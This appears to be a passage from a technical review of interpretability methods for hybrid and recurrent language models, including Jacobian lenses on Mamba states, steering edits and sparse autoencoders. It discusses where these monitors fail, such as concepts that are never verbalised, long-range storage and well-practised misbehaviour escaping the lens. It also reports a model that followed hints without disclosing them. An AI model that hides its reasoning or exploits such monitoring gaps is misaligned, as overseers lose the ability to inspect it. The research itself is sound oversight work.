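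Interventions that researchers train or tune need particular caution. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in a model's activity along which swapping values between two runs changes the answer. In a small transformer reading a film review, swapping the whole vector at one position moved the answer by 0.09 on the study's scale, while swapping only its component along the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Across six models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places tested. If swapping the whole vector barely changes the answer, the model probably makes little use of that place normally, and most of the larger effect comes from training the direction.

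### When attention does the recalling

In a hybrid model, a recurrent layer may contribute nothing to recall, or even to the model's output as a whole. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, found an extreme case in transformers converted into hybrids after training, with standard attention covering the last 64 tokens and linear attention covering the rest. A converted Mistral-7B averaged 65.5 percent on six benchmarks with both parts, 65.6 with linear attention switched off, and 34.8 with only linear attention, about the same as with no attention of either kind. After conversion, the model made no use of its recurrent state. Randomly switching off the 64-token window during conversion training helped prevent this.

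Hybrids trained from scratch use their recurrent layers, but perhaps not to look up facts. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in up to 4,096 tokens of text and asked two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 to find it. Every model scored zero when all its attention heads were turned off while it answered, and repeating the text and question did not help. Jamba still scored almost perfectly with five of the 32 heads in each attention layer left on.

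The researchers conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. But silencing all attention also lowered Jamba's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 42 points, so the recurrent layers may have held the fact while the network was too damaged to output it. A more selective experiment on RecurrentGemma-2B supports their conclusion better. When they blocked attention only to the tokens of the hidden fact, and only while the model was answering, accuracy fell from 50.3 to 3.7 percent.

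*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that removing whole layers can be a misleading test of which type of layer matters more. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the 18 recurrent layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to about 268,000, while removing the six attention layers raised it to 625. This difference doesn't prove that the recurrent layers matter more, because removing 18 random layers raised perplexity even further, to about 1.7 million. Removing six random layers raised it to about 350 on average when the first layer stayed in place, and to about 204,000 in one trial that removed the first layer. Much of the increase therefore depends on how many layers are removed and whether the first is among them.

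What the recurrent state holds may depend on how much attention is available. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) converted a transformer with a billion parameters into a mostly recurrent model but kept the ten attention heads most important for retrieval. The hybrid achieved over 95 percent of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. With those heads in place, they could also shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss. They suggest that large states often make up for missing retrieval. If so, the state of a hybrid like K3 may contain fewer exact details than that of a pure Mamba model of the same size.

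### Forcing information through the recurrent layers

To learn what a hybrid's recurrent state can carry, a researcher has to keep the model from retrieving the fact through attention. RecurrentGemma's attention layers cover only the last 2,048 tokens, so one option is to place the fact further back. The researcher should also state at the start of the prompt what the model will have to remember, as in the phonebook test, so that the state needs to hold only one item.

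A gap longer than one attention layer's reach does not by itself show that the recurrent state carried a fact. One attention layer can copy the fact to a token 2,000 positions later, and the next can copy it onward from there. The 9-billion-parameter RecurrentGemma has 12 attention layers, which could in principle relay a fact across about 24,500 tokens without using the recurrent state. A convincing test must therefore use a longer gap or block attention across some boundary in the text.

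K3's attention layers can attend to the whole text, so blocking is the only option. The researcher could run the model on a passage, delete the passage's entries from every attention cache, keep the recurrent states, and then ask the model about the passage. Deleting an equally long passage that doesn't contain the answer would show how much harm the deletion itself does. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) uses a milder intervention to find which attention layers matter for recall. It sets the query and key matrices of one layer at a time to zero, so that layer weights all visible tokens equally instead of being shut off.

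Patching only the recurrent states, as in the Beijing and Shanghai example, would still let the model get the city from either those states or the attention cache. If the answer did not change, the model got the city from the cache, but the recurrent layers may still have helped to put it there. K3's attention layers sit above recurrent layers, so the keys and values they cache already include what the recurrent layers read from their states.

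## Translating the state into words with a Jacobian lens

Koren and colleagues read the state of a one-layer Mamba with a method that requires a list of the possible queries. Nobody can make that list for a deep model, but the Jacobian lens works without it. The lens measures how small changes to a model's internal activity usually affect what the model writes afterwards, and uses this to translate the activity into a ranked list of words.

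### From small changes to words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed the lens for the residual stream of transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If we add 0.01 to one number in the residual stream halfway up the model, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the numbers in the final layer's vectors at the current token and later ones. If one of those numbers rises by 0.02, its rate of response is 2. A Jacobian matrix lists all these rates, with a column for each number we could change and a row for each number that could respond.

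The rates differ from text to text. In one text a trace of "France" might push the model towards "Paris", and in another towards "wine". Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the matrix over token positions and over 1,000 texts. This cancels many of the effects that belong to a single text and leaves each direction's general tendency to make the model produce a word, either now or later. If J is the average matrix for a layer and h is the residual-stream vector there, the readout is

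lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

where W is the matrix that normally turns the final vector into a score for every word, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before W. If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The tuned lens, which Paulo and colleagues tried on Mamba, learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer before the intermediate steps. On a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with "red" through the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38 percent of the way up the model, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, offers an explanation. A matrix trained to predict the final layer picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including things that later layers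 have yet to work out. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing, so it mostly picks up the concept itself. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and describes how the two differ when the activity is not normally distributed or the model responds nonlinearly.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to change the model's answers. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They compare these readable concepts to a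 "global workspace", an idea from theories of the human mind in which selected information is available to many mental processes at once.

### Two lenses for a recurrent state

Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid extended the method to Mamba in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. The method can be applied to a recurrent state, even though the state doesn't share the residual stream's coordinates, because it uses only the rates at which the final vector changes with each number in the state.

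A number in the state can influence the output by two routes. The layer reads the state at the current token, and the result goes up to the higher layers. The state also carries over to the next token, where the layer shrinks it and reads it again. Let rₜ be the effect of changing the state at token t through the current reading alone, and gₜ the effect through both routes. If Aₜ₊₁ is the factor by which the next token shrinks the state, then

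gₜ = rₜ + gₜ₊₁Aₜ₊₁

At the last token, g equals r because no token follows, and the calculation runs backwards from there. For example, if the state is a single number that halves at every token, and r is 2, 0 and 1 at the last three tokens, then g is 1 at the third, 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 at the second, and 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 at the first. Changing the state at the second token has no effect through that token's own reading, but it has an effect through the third token's reading because half of the change remains.

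Averaging r over many texts gives a readout-only lens, and averaging g gives a full-path lens. Even the readout-only lens includes some effects on later tokens, because higher layers can pass the current reading forward. New writes don't appear in the formula because the layer computes them from its input, which the layer's state at that point cannot influence.

The derivation should also work for the delta rule, since that update is linear in the state too. For Kimi Delta Attention, the matrix (I − βkkᵀ)Diag(α) would replace A. But Wang and Reid fitted their state lenses only to Mamba layers, so the readouts from K3 may not be as clear.

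Both lenses apply the same average matrix to every text, whatever the current token's query is. If the queries in the fitting texts were split evenly between two keys, and later layers treated both results alike, each lens would in effect average the two stored values, much as Wagh and Singh averaged parts of the state before applying their probe. A lens can therefore detect a value that the current query does not retrieve, but it mixes that value with others and does not show which key it belongs to. For a state that records Ann in Beijing and Bob in Shanghai, the lens might list both cities without showing who lives where. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the original lens, which lists concepts without the relations between them.

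### Recovering concepts the model never writes

The researchers fitted lenses to a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion parameters each. They also included a transformer, Pythia-2.8B, for comparison, and Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Each fit used 1,000 Wikipedia texts cut to 128 tokens.

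They then ran 551 prompts from six families of tasks, taken from the Anthropic study. These cover questions with an unstated middle step (multihop), tasks across languages, arithmetic, rhyming verse, word association and typo correction. Each prompt involves at least one known concept that the model should work out on the way. The score depends on this concept's best rank in the lens's word list at any layer. A concept that always ranks first scores 1, one that always ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never reaches the top 100 scores 0.

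For Mamba-2, with the full-path lens on the state, the scores were:

| Task family | Residual stream | State | Both combined | Shuffled state | Residual stream with shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 | 0.312 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
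| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 | 0.117 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 | 0.350 |

The last two columns are controls, for which the researchers shuffled the numbers in the state in a fixed random order before applying the lens. This keeps the values but destroys their match with the lens's columns. On multihop questions, shuffling reduced the state's score almost to zero, and adding the shuffled state to the residual stream made the combined readout worse than the residual stream alone, so the real state clearly contributed something. The evidence on poetry is much weaker. Combining the two readouts raised the score from 0.029 to 0.114, but a shuffled state raised it to 0.092, so most of the gain did not depend on the state's contents.

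The gap between the first two columns is also partly due to a weak residual lens. On Mamba-2, the simple logit lens beat the residual Jacobian lens in three of the six families. On arithmetic, the tuned lens scored 0.666, which reduces the state lens's lead from 0.335 to 0.129. The state lens still beat all three residual readouts in every family.

Averaging may partly explain the residual lens's low scores. At random positions in 200 new texts, Mamba-2's individual residual Jacobians had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 in the bottom layer, rising to 0.54 near the top. When matrices differ this much, their average can be a poor approximation of any one of them. The researchers did not establish that averaging causes the low scores, and they did not make the same comparison for the state across Mamba generations.

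In the remaining models, the better of the two state lenses beat the residual lens in five families for Mamba-1, five for one Mamba-3 model and four for the other. Adding the residual and state readouts together beat the residual lens alone in at least five families for every Mamba model and in four for Nemotron.

These scores describe what someone can find when they already know which word to look for, and they use whichever of Mamba-2's 63 layers with a fitted lens ranks that word best. A monitor would know neither the word nor the best layer, and would have to sort the relevant word from everything else the lens lists. Restricting both readouts to the middle half of the layers lowered Mamba-2's multihop scores to 0.444 for the state and 0.313 for the residual stream, so at least the state's advantage does not depend on a chance high ranking in a layer near one end.

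### Seattle, May and lists of 80 words

Reading a recurrent state should be most useful when the model has to retain a concept while it processes other tokens. In one prompt, Mamba-2 had to say what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle, and it correctly answered Canada. The prompt never mentions Seattle, but the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the final token.

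The trace shows that Seattle stayed readable in memory, but not whether the model used it as a reasoning step to reach the answer. The question depends on the state of Washington, and a model could get from the Space Needle to Washington without using Seattle.

The reverse happened when a prompt asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald. "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the top 100 in the state. The model still correctly answered 5. A monitor reading only the state would have missed the month, and one reading only the residual stream would have missed Seattle for several tokens. Both prompts are selected examples, so we can't infer from them which pattern is more common.

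For a broader test, the researchers gave the models lists of 80 words, such as 20 countries followed by 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the words read so far appeared in the state lens's top five at any layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the count averaged 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron. It was 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports 0.7 for the residual stream of the transformer Qwen3.6-27B.

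The counts depend heavily on the method. With lenses at only some of its layers, Mamba-1 appeared to hold 0.3 words instead of 7.5. When the researchers decomposed the translated state into a small number of word directions instead of taking the top five, the count rose to about 18.7 for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2. None of these figures measures the state's capacity, which is far higher according to counting arguments.

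It is also unclear whether the lens was finding memories of particular words. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a list from a single category, nearly all 80 words appeared in the residual lens's top 25 after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read, because the lens was picking up the category. A similar effect could inflate the Mamba counts near the end of a list, where the last 20 words were all cities. Counting how many unread cities also appear would show whether the lens was finding remembered words or just the category. The researchers saved only how many words appeared at each comma, not which ones, so the results cannot show whether the countries from the start of the list were still there.

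### Putting a word into the state

Researchers can also use lens directions to change the state. In one experiment, they told the model that someone might inject a word into its activity and asked whether it detected one. While the model read this question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the state, at eight times the usual size of the activity. They also supplied the start of the model's answer, in which it claims to have detected a thought, and stopped just before the word that would name it. A trial succeeded if the injected word was the model's top prediction for the next token.

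Nemotron produced the injected word in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. Adding the word to the residual stream instead worked in only 6 trials for Mamba-3 and none for Nemotron. Without the injection, "lightning" ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron, so chance cannot explain the successes.

The result shows that a word placed only in the recurrent state can reach the output at a later token, which confirms in two of the models that the lens has found directions with real effects. The test is less about introspection than it sounds, because the supplied opening already states that the model has detected something, so the model never has to decide whether anything is there. The direction was also chosen for its tendency to make the model produce that word.

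In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to name a member of a category, such as a country, and tried to change its answer, for example from "Canada" to "Brazil". They compared two kinds of edit. Coordinate exchange, which comes from the Anthropic study, measures how much of the activity lies along each of the two word directions and swaps the amounts. Sign-guarded steering, their own method, takes the absolute value of the amount along the old word's direction, subtracts that much of the old direction and adds the same amount of the new one.

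The difference matters when an amount is negative. Suppose the directions are at right angles and the activity has 3 units of Canada and 1 of Brazil. Exchange gives 1 unit of Canada and 3 of Brazil, and guarded steering gives 0 and 4, so both move the activity towards Brazil. If the activity instead has −3 units of Canada and 1 of Brazil, exchange gives 1 and −3, which moves it away from Brazil, while guarded steering gives −6 and 4. Exchange also moves the activity away from the new word whenever the activity already has more of the new word than of the old one.

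The table shows how often the new word entered the model's top five predictions.

| Model | Exchange, state and residual stream | Guarded, state and residual stream | Exchange, state only | Guarded, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 7% | 65% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 0.3% | 77% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 1% | 91% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% | 0% | 79% |

Random changes of the same size to the state almost never worked, and reversing the guarded edit on Mamba-2 pushed the new word further down the list in all 335 trials. The direction of the edit therefore matters, but so does its size, which the comparison did not equalise. Capping guarded edits of Mamba-2's state at a small fixed size reduced the number of successes from 258 to 49, although the new word still rose in the rankings in nearly every trial.

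Guarded steering pushes towards the new word whatever the state contained beforehand. Its success shows that the state can drive the output. Exchange only rearranges what is already present, so its success would have been better evidence that the model was using these directions for its original answer. However, exchange hardly ever worked when applied to the state alone.

### Reading, saying and reasoning

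A model can output a concept's name without being able to use the concept. Suppose a question asks for Einstein's first name. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in the model's reasoning, the answer should change from "Albert" to "Isaac". But when the researchers applied guarded steering to both the state and the residual stream, Nemotron and all three pure Mamba models they steered answered "Newton", producing the inserted name instead of answering the question about it.

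Across 90 questions of this type, guarded steering in both places made Mamba-3 output the inserted concept 74 times and never the correct new answer. Nemotron output the concept 73 times and the correct new answer once. Coordinate exchange produced the correct new answer in 6 or 7 trials for the pure Mamba models and 15 for Nemotron. Most failures of coordinate exchange left the model's first token unchanged.

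Mamba-3 did much better when the researchers steered only its state. It gave the requested answer on 16 of the 90 questions, including one that it would have answered that way without any edit. In one case, replacing an elephant with a snake changed the answer to "tongue", as intended, but when they also edited the residual stream, the model answered "snake". When they steered the residual stream alone, the model also never gave the requested answer, and it gave the inserted concept 63 times. This suggests that editing the residual stream sends the word straight to the output and overrides the reasoning, but the researchers don't settle on a mechanism. State-only steering hardly worked in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Nemotron, where it produced 1, 2 and 5 requested answers respectively.

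Some of the weakness comes from the models, because an edit cannot lead a model to a fact it hasn't learned, such as Newton's first name. Before any edit, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 answered only 20, 25 and 27 of the 90 questions correctly, while Nemotron answered 49.

The three abilities also vary separately between models. On multihop questions, the combined readout scored 0.679 in Mamba-2 and 0.484 in Mamba-3, so Mamba-2 was easier to read. But Mamba-3 named far more injected words and gave far more of the requested answers under state-only steering.

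A further reason for caution is that the words the lens reads in the state may not be necessary for the model's answers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* deleted up to ten of the word directions most active in Mamba-2's state at each position, throughout the middle half of the model. The model still gave correct answers to all 37 questions that it had answered correctly before the deletion. The residual stream may have carried the same information, or the state may have kept another copy in directions that the lens doesn't cover, as happened when Jiang deleted a probe's direction for parity.

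A concept that appears in the state gives overseers a reason to look further. They have to insert the concept and watch the output to show that it could affect what the model writes. To show that the model reasons with it, they have to replace it with another concept and get the specific answer that follows from the new one.

A related experiment tests whether a model can deliberately keep a word in mind. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, and "orange" appeared in the lens. The Mamba models showed no such control. In Mamba-2, the target word appeared in the state lens's top five 15 percent of the time when the model was told to focus on it, 20 percent in the control condition and 17 percent when told to suppress it. Pythia also failed, but the much larger Qwen3.6-27B succeeded, at 38 percent against 7. Model size or training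 may therefore explain the failure better than the recurrent architecture.

### What the lens leaves out

The lens has one direction for each entry in the vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a word's rank depends on how far the activity points along that word's direction. A concept whose name takes several tokens has no single direction, so "blackmail" showed up in Claude only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a partial remedy by collecting passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and averaging the model's activity at the point where the word would come next. This worked about as well for multi-token names as for single-token ones, but it requires choosing the vocabulary in advance. Reading out a plan that takes a sentence to describe would need a further method.

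The lens also finds only what the model is disposed to say, and models can compute with information they are not about to put into words. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. As it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count directly, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count in both cases, but the lens revealed it only when the task required stating it. For this reason, among others, Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient, and they warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might escape it.

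A Jacobian lens can miss content even when the model could put it into words. Wang and Reid found this in Ouro, a transformer that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the model represented Italy in the second and third passes. But an average Jacobian fitted from one pass to the next lost this content, because the model converts its results into a form close to words at the end of each pass and then re-encodes them nonlinearly.

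The lenses were fitted on 128-token texts, excluding the first 16 positions and the last one, so they count only effects that appear within about 110 tokens. Slow channels in a recurrent state can hold information for much longer, and something stored now for use 5,000 tokens later might have almost no effect in the meantime. Fitting the lenses on longer texts would help, but averaging could still hide rare, distant uses.

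A Jacobian lens can also raise false alarms. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* tested one on a Qwen2.5-7B model that sometimes followed hints without disclosing it. A detector based on the lens scored 0.746 at spotting these cases, while one that used only word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin set beforehand. However, the lens detector stayed near chance on control inputs with no hidden behaviour.

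The pure Mamba models in these experiments have at most 2.8 billion parameters. Nemotron is larger, but its attention layers keep a key-value cache that neither the residual lens nor the state lens reads directly. In Nemotron, an earlier version of the edit, which kept the sign that the guarded version ignores, produced 31 of 90 requested answers when applied to the residual stream and none when applied to the state. In K3, the lenses would likewise not directly read the caches of 24 attention layers.

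## Dictionary learning on what each token writes

With the Jacobian lens, researchers can only describe a recurrent state's contents using words in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of atoms, so it could in principle find contents that have no one-word name. Most researchers who work with sparse autoencoders on recurrent models have trained them on the vectors that each layer passes to the next. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained them on the recurrent state itself and gave each atom the same shape as one token's write to that state.

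### Dictionaries for the residual stream

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied whether Mamba and transformers learn similar features. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 atoms on the residual stream after every layer of Mamba-130M and of the transformer Pythia-160M, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia atom, they found the Mamba atom whose activity correlated most strongly with it. These best correlations averaged 0.681. Searching so many candidates produces some correlation by chance, but with random dictionaries of the same size and sparsity the average almost never exceeded 0.196.

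Two Pythia models trained from different random seeds scored 0.725 on the same measure, so switching to Mamba changed the features only slightly more than retraining the transformer did. Even two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model reached only 0.806.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* that 99.98 percent of the atoms from one layer of Mamba-130M align with an atom from Pythia-70M. Their measure divides the number of tokens on which both atoms are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted scores above 0.35 as aligned, a cutoff they chose after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even the best-matched pair was therefore active together on only 41 percent of the tokens that activated either atom. They also did not compare the scores with a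 random baseline. If a Pythia atom were active on every token, its score with any Mamba atom would equal the fraction of tokens on which the Mamba atom was active. Scores in this range could therefore come from very active atoms with nothing in common.

In the first version of their paper, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) also traced how Mamba predicts B after a second A when the text already contains A followed by B. The state of layer 17 mattered most. Replacing what entered that layer's recurrence one token after B lowered the model's raw score for B by 9 to 17 points, while replacing what entered at B itself had no effect. The short convolution had delayed the information by one token, as it did in most of the small Mamba models that Arora, Rathi and colleagues studied. Labeling a write by the token at which it occurs may therefore identify the wrong token.

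A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active atoms. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* trains one for each layer of a four-layer Mamba trained on children's stories. One atom became active after "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", where the model predicted "hungry". Activating it artificially after "I'm so" alone changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". The author traced the atom back to the word "eat" by unrolling the recurrence, much as Ali and colleagues did. But the trace treats the convolution as a simple rescaling, so it could miss the one-token delay that Wang and colleagues found. Each transcoder also replaces a whole layer without examining the state inside it.

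### Atoms with the shape of a write

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small hybrid that Young mainly studied, the state of each recurrent head is a 128 × 128 matrix. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would treat this matrix as a list of 16,384 numbers, and each of its atoms would also have 16,384 numbers. But each token writes the outer product of a key and a value, which have 128 numbers each. Young's atoms are also outer products of two such vectors, so each needs only 256 numbers.

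A matrix built this way has rank 1, so its rows are all multiples of a single vector. For example, the key (1, 2) and the value (3, 1) give a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). A matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) does not have rank 1, so at least two tokens must have contributed to it. An ordinary "flat" atom can have rank 1 or higher and may blend several writes, while an atom restricted to rank 1 can represent a single write.

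The restriction makes the reconstruction of the state less accurate. In Young's comparison, the squared error rose by 8 percent in layer 1, 4 percent in layer 9 and 75 percent in layer 17.

Young describes the right shape as rank 1 for Gated DeltaNet, rank 2 for RWKV-7 and diagonal for Mamba-2. The Mamba-2 label is misleading because, although the forget gate is simple, each token's write is still a key multiplied by a value, which has rank 1. RWKV-7 erases under one key and writes under another, so the two changes together can have rank 2. Gated DeltaNet uses the same key for both, so its change has rank 1. The same is true of the Kimi Delta Attention layers in K3 and of Gated DeltaNet-2, by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, whose separate gates for erasing and writing don't change the rank. *Sparse Delta Memory* replaces the dense key-value product with sparse writes to a much larger memory,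 so it would probably need a different kind of atom.

### Training on states and testing on writes

Young trained the dictionary on a head's states rather than its writes, despite the method's name. Running 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each through Qwen3.5-0.8B and saving the state after every token gave about five million states per head. After subtracting the average state, Young trained the autoencoder to reconstruct each state from about 32 of its 2,048 atoms. The training objective was to minimise squared error, with an extra term to revive atoms that had fallen out of use. This objective does not reward an atom for resembling a single token's write, but recent writes have faded least and so may be the easiest to detect in the state.

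The main experiment tests whether an atom can replace a write. At a chosen token, Young finds the atom with the largest coefficient in the autoencoder's description of the state, removes the token's own write from the state, inserts the atom scaled by its coefficient, and runs the model onward from there. Young then compares the model's predicted word probabilities with those of an unmodified run using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. One control deletes the write without replacing it, and the other inserts a random atom with the same coefficient.

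Young ran this test at 4,851 positions, using one head in each of three layers. The atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4 percent of the positions. The table gives the median divergence in nats.

| Layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

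The result holds for every head in layer 9 that could be tested. Fifteen of the 16 heads had active atoms, and their success rates ranged from 82.6 to 93.2 percent. Weighting each atom equally, rather than each position, lowered the main head's rate only slightly, to 89.8 percent.

The percentages overstate how well the atoms work as substitutes, because any improvement over deletion counts as a success. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the atom was more than 70 percent of the divergence after deletion. The absolute sizes are also uncertain. In a separate test of one atom in layer 9, deleting the write changed the output by a median of only 0.0005 nats, about two thousand times less than in the table, and Young does not explain the difference.

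Deletion is also harsher than it sounds in Gated DeltaNet, because it does not restore the old value that the delta rule erased. Suppose the state returns (3, 1) for the key (1, 0), and a token writes (0, 4) under that key at full strength. The layer removes (3, 1) and adds (0, 4). Young's deletion removes (0, 4) but does not restore (3, 1), so the key returns (0, 0). Skipping the token's update would have preserved the old value and made a fairer comparison. Mamba-2 does not have this problem because it never erases.

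### Does the atom carry what the token wrote?

If atoms succeed because they reproduce writes, those that resemble writes more closely should do better. Young divided the active atoms into two groups by their cosine similarity to the writes they replaced. The 222 "registers" had an average similarity of 0.26, and the 94 "bundles" had almost none. Yet replacing a write with a register beat deleting it at 91.4 percent of positions, compared with 89.0 percent for bundles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

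Even 0.26 is a loose match, since an atom with that similarity, scaled as well as possible, accounts for only about 7 percent of the write's squared size. But it is about 190 times the similarity of a random match. The score is also strict, because the similarity of two rank-1 matrices is the product of the similarities of their key sides and their value sides, so an atom that matches at 0.5 on each side scores only 0.25.

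Another of Young's comparisons suggests why poor matches might succeed. Young trained a flat autoencoder on the same states, used it to rebuild the state at each position, and took the strongest singular pattern of each rebuilt state. Replacing the token's write with this pattern, scaled to the same size, beat deletion at 91.36 percent of 1,851 positions, compared with 91.25 percent for the purpose-built atoms.

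Young attributes this to forgetting, which leaves a single pattern dominant in the state, so both methods find the same direction. But the strongest pattern in a state describes what the state mostly contains, which may have little to do with the latest token. If inserting that pattern works as well as inserting a learned atom, beating deletion does not show that the replacement carries what the token wrote. The replacement may do better only because it brings the head's output back towards its usual value. Neither of Young's controls can rule this out, because one inserts nothing and the other inserts something random. Inserting the head's average write, or a write from an unrelated text, would be a better test.

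Resemblance did matter when the atoms were larger. One bundle atom that Young enlarged to the full size of the token's write did about 13 times as much damage as deletion. Registers enlarged the same way still did less damage than deletion.

### Models where the replacement fails

The method worked well on one other model, Mamba-2-370M, and failed on three.

| Model | Positions tested | Atom beats deletion |
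|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 600 | 48% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

The atoms in the last three rows did no better than deletion, since two equally good methods would each win about half the time. The best evidence for matching the atom's shape to the write comes from a smaller test on Mamba-2, where the purpose-built atoms beat deletion at 82.9 percent of positions, compared with 76.3 percent for the flat autoencoder. Both the purpose-built atoms and the flat autoencoder failed on RWKV-7.

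In DeltaNet, Young found six register atoms with a median similarity of 0.997 to the model's writes, by far the closest match in the study, but replacement still failed. Young points out that this model has no forget gate, so its state adds up the whole text, and one pattern accounts for about 98 percent of the variance. An atom may therefore match the average direction of the writes but miss what distinguishes one token's write from another's. Close resemblance to the writes is neither necessary nor sufficient for an atom to succeed, and on Mamba-2 the correlation between resemblance and success was 0.008.

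The failure on Qwen3.5-4B matters more for oversight, because that model uses the same update rule as the small one and is closer in size to the models people use. Young argues that the larger model's dictionary was not undertrained, because it had a lower reconstruction error than the small model's. That is weak evidence, since the error varies by a factor of about 40 between heads even within layer 9 of the small model. Young tested only one head of the larger model, so a different head might have worked.

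As a remedy, Young proposes a training objective that rewards atoms for matching writes as well as for rebuilding the state. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that a compressed state has to support further reads and writes, so approximating the matrix is not enough. Matching the writes better may still not help, given what happened with DeltaNet.

### From an atom to a word's score

Young also derives a formula for how an atom affects the model's next word. Let p be the atom's key side and u its value side, and suppose we add a small amount ε of the atom to the state, so that the state changes by D = εpuᵀ. At the next token, Gated DeltaNet treats the modified and unmodified states in the same way and adds the same new write to both. Subtracting one from the other cancels the write, which leaves

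D′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)D

where α is the forget gate, β the write strength and k the new token's key. If p is at right angles to k, the erasing term has no effect and the change simply shrinks by α. If p overlaps with k, the new token partly overwrites the change.

Assume that later keys hardly overlap with p. After several tokens, the change is εG puᵀ, where G is the product of the forget gates. A query q then retrieves εG(p·q)u. The key side determines how strongly the query picks up the atom, and the value side determines what the head outputs. A matrix O, called the output projection, converts that output into a contribution to the residual stream. Finally, the model compares the result with a vector e for each word. The change in a word's raw score is therefore approximately

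ε × G × (p·q) × (Ou·e)

For example, suppose ε is 1 and two forget gates of 0.9 leave 0.81 of the atom. If the atom's key side has a dot product of 0.5 with the query, and its projected value side has a dot product of 2 with the word's output vector, the word's score rises by 0.81 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.81.

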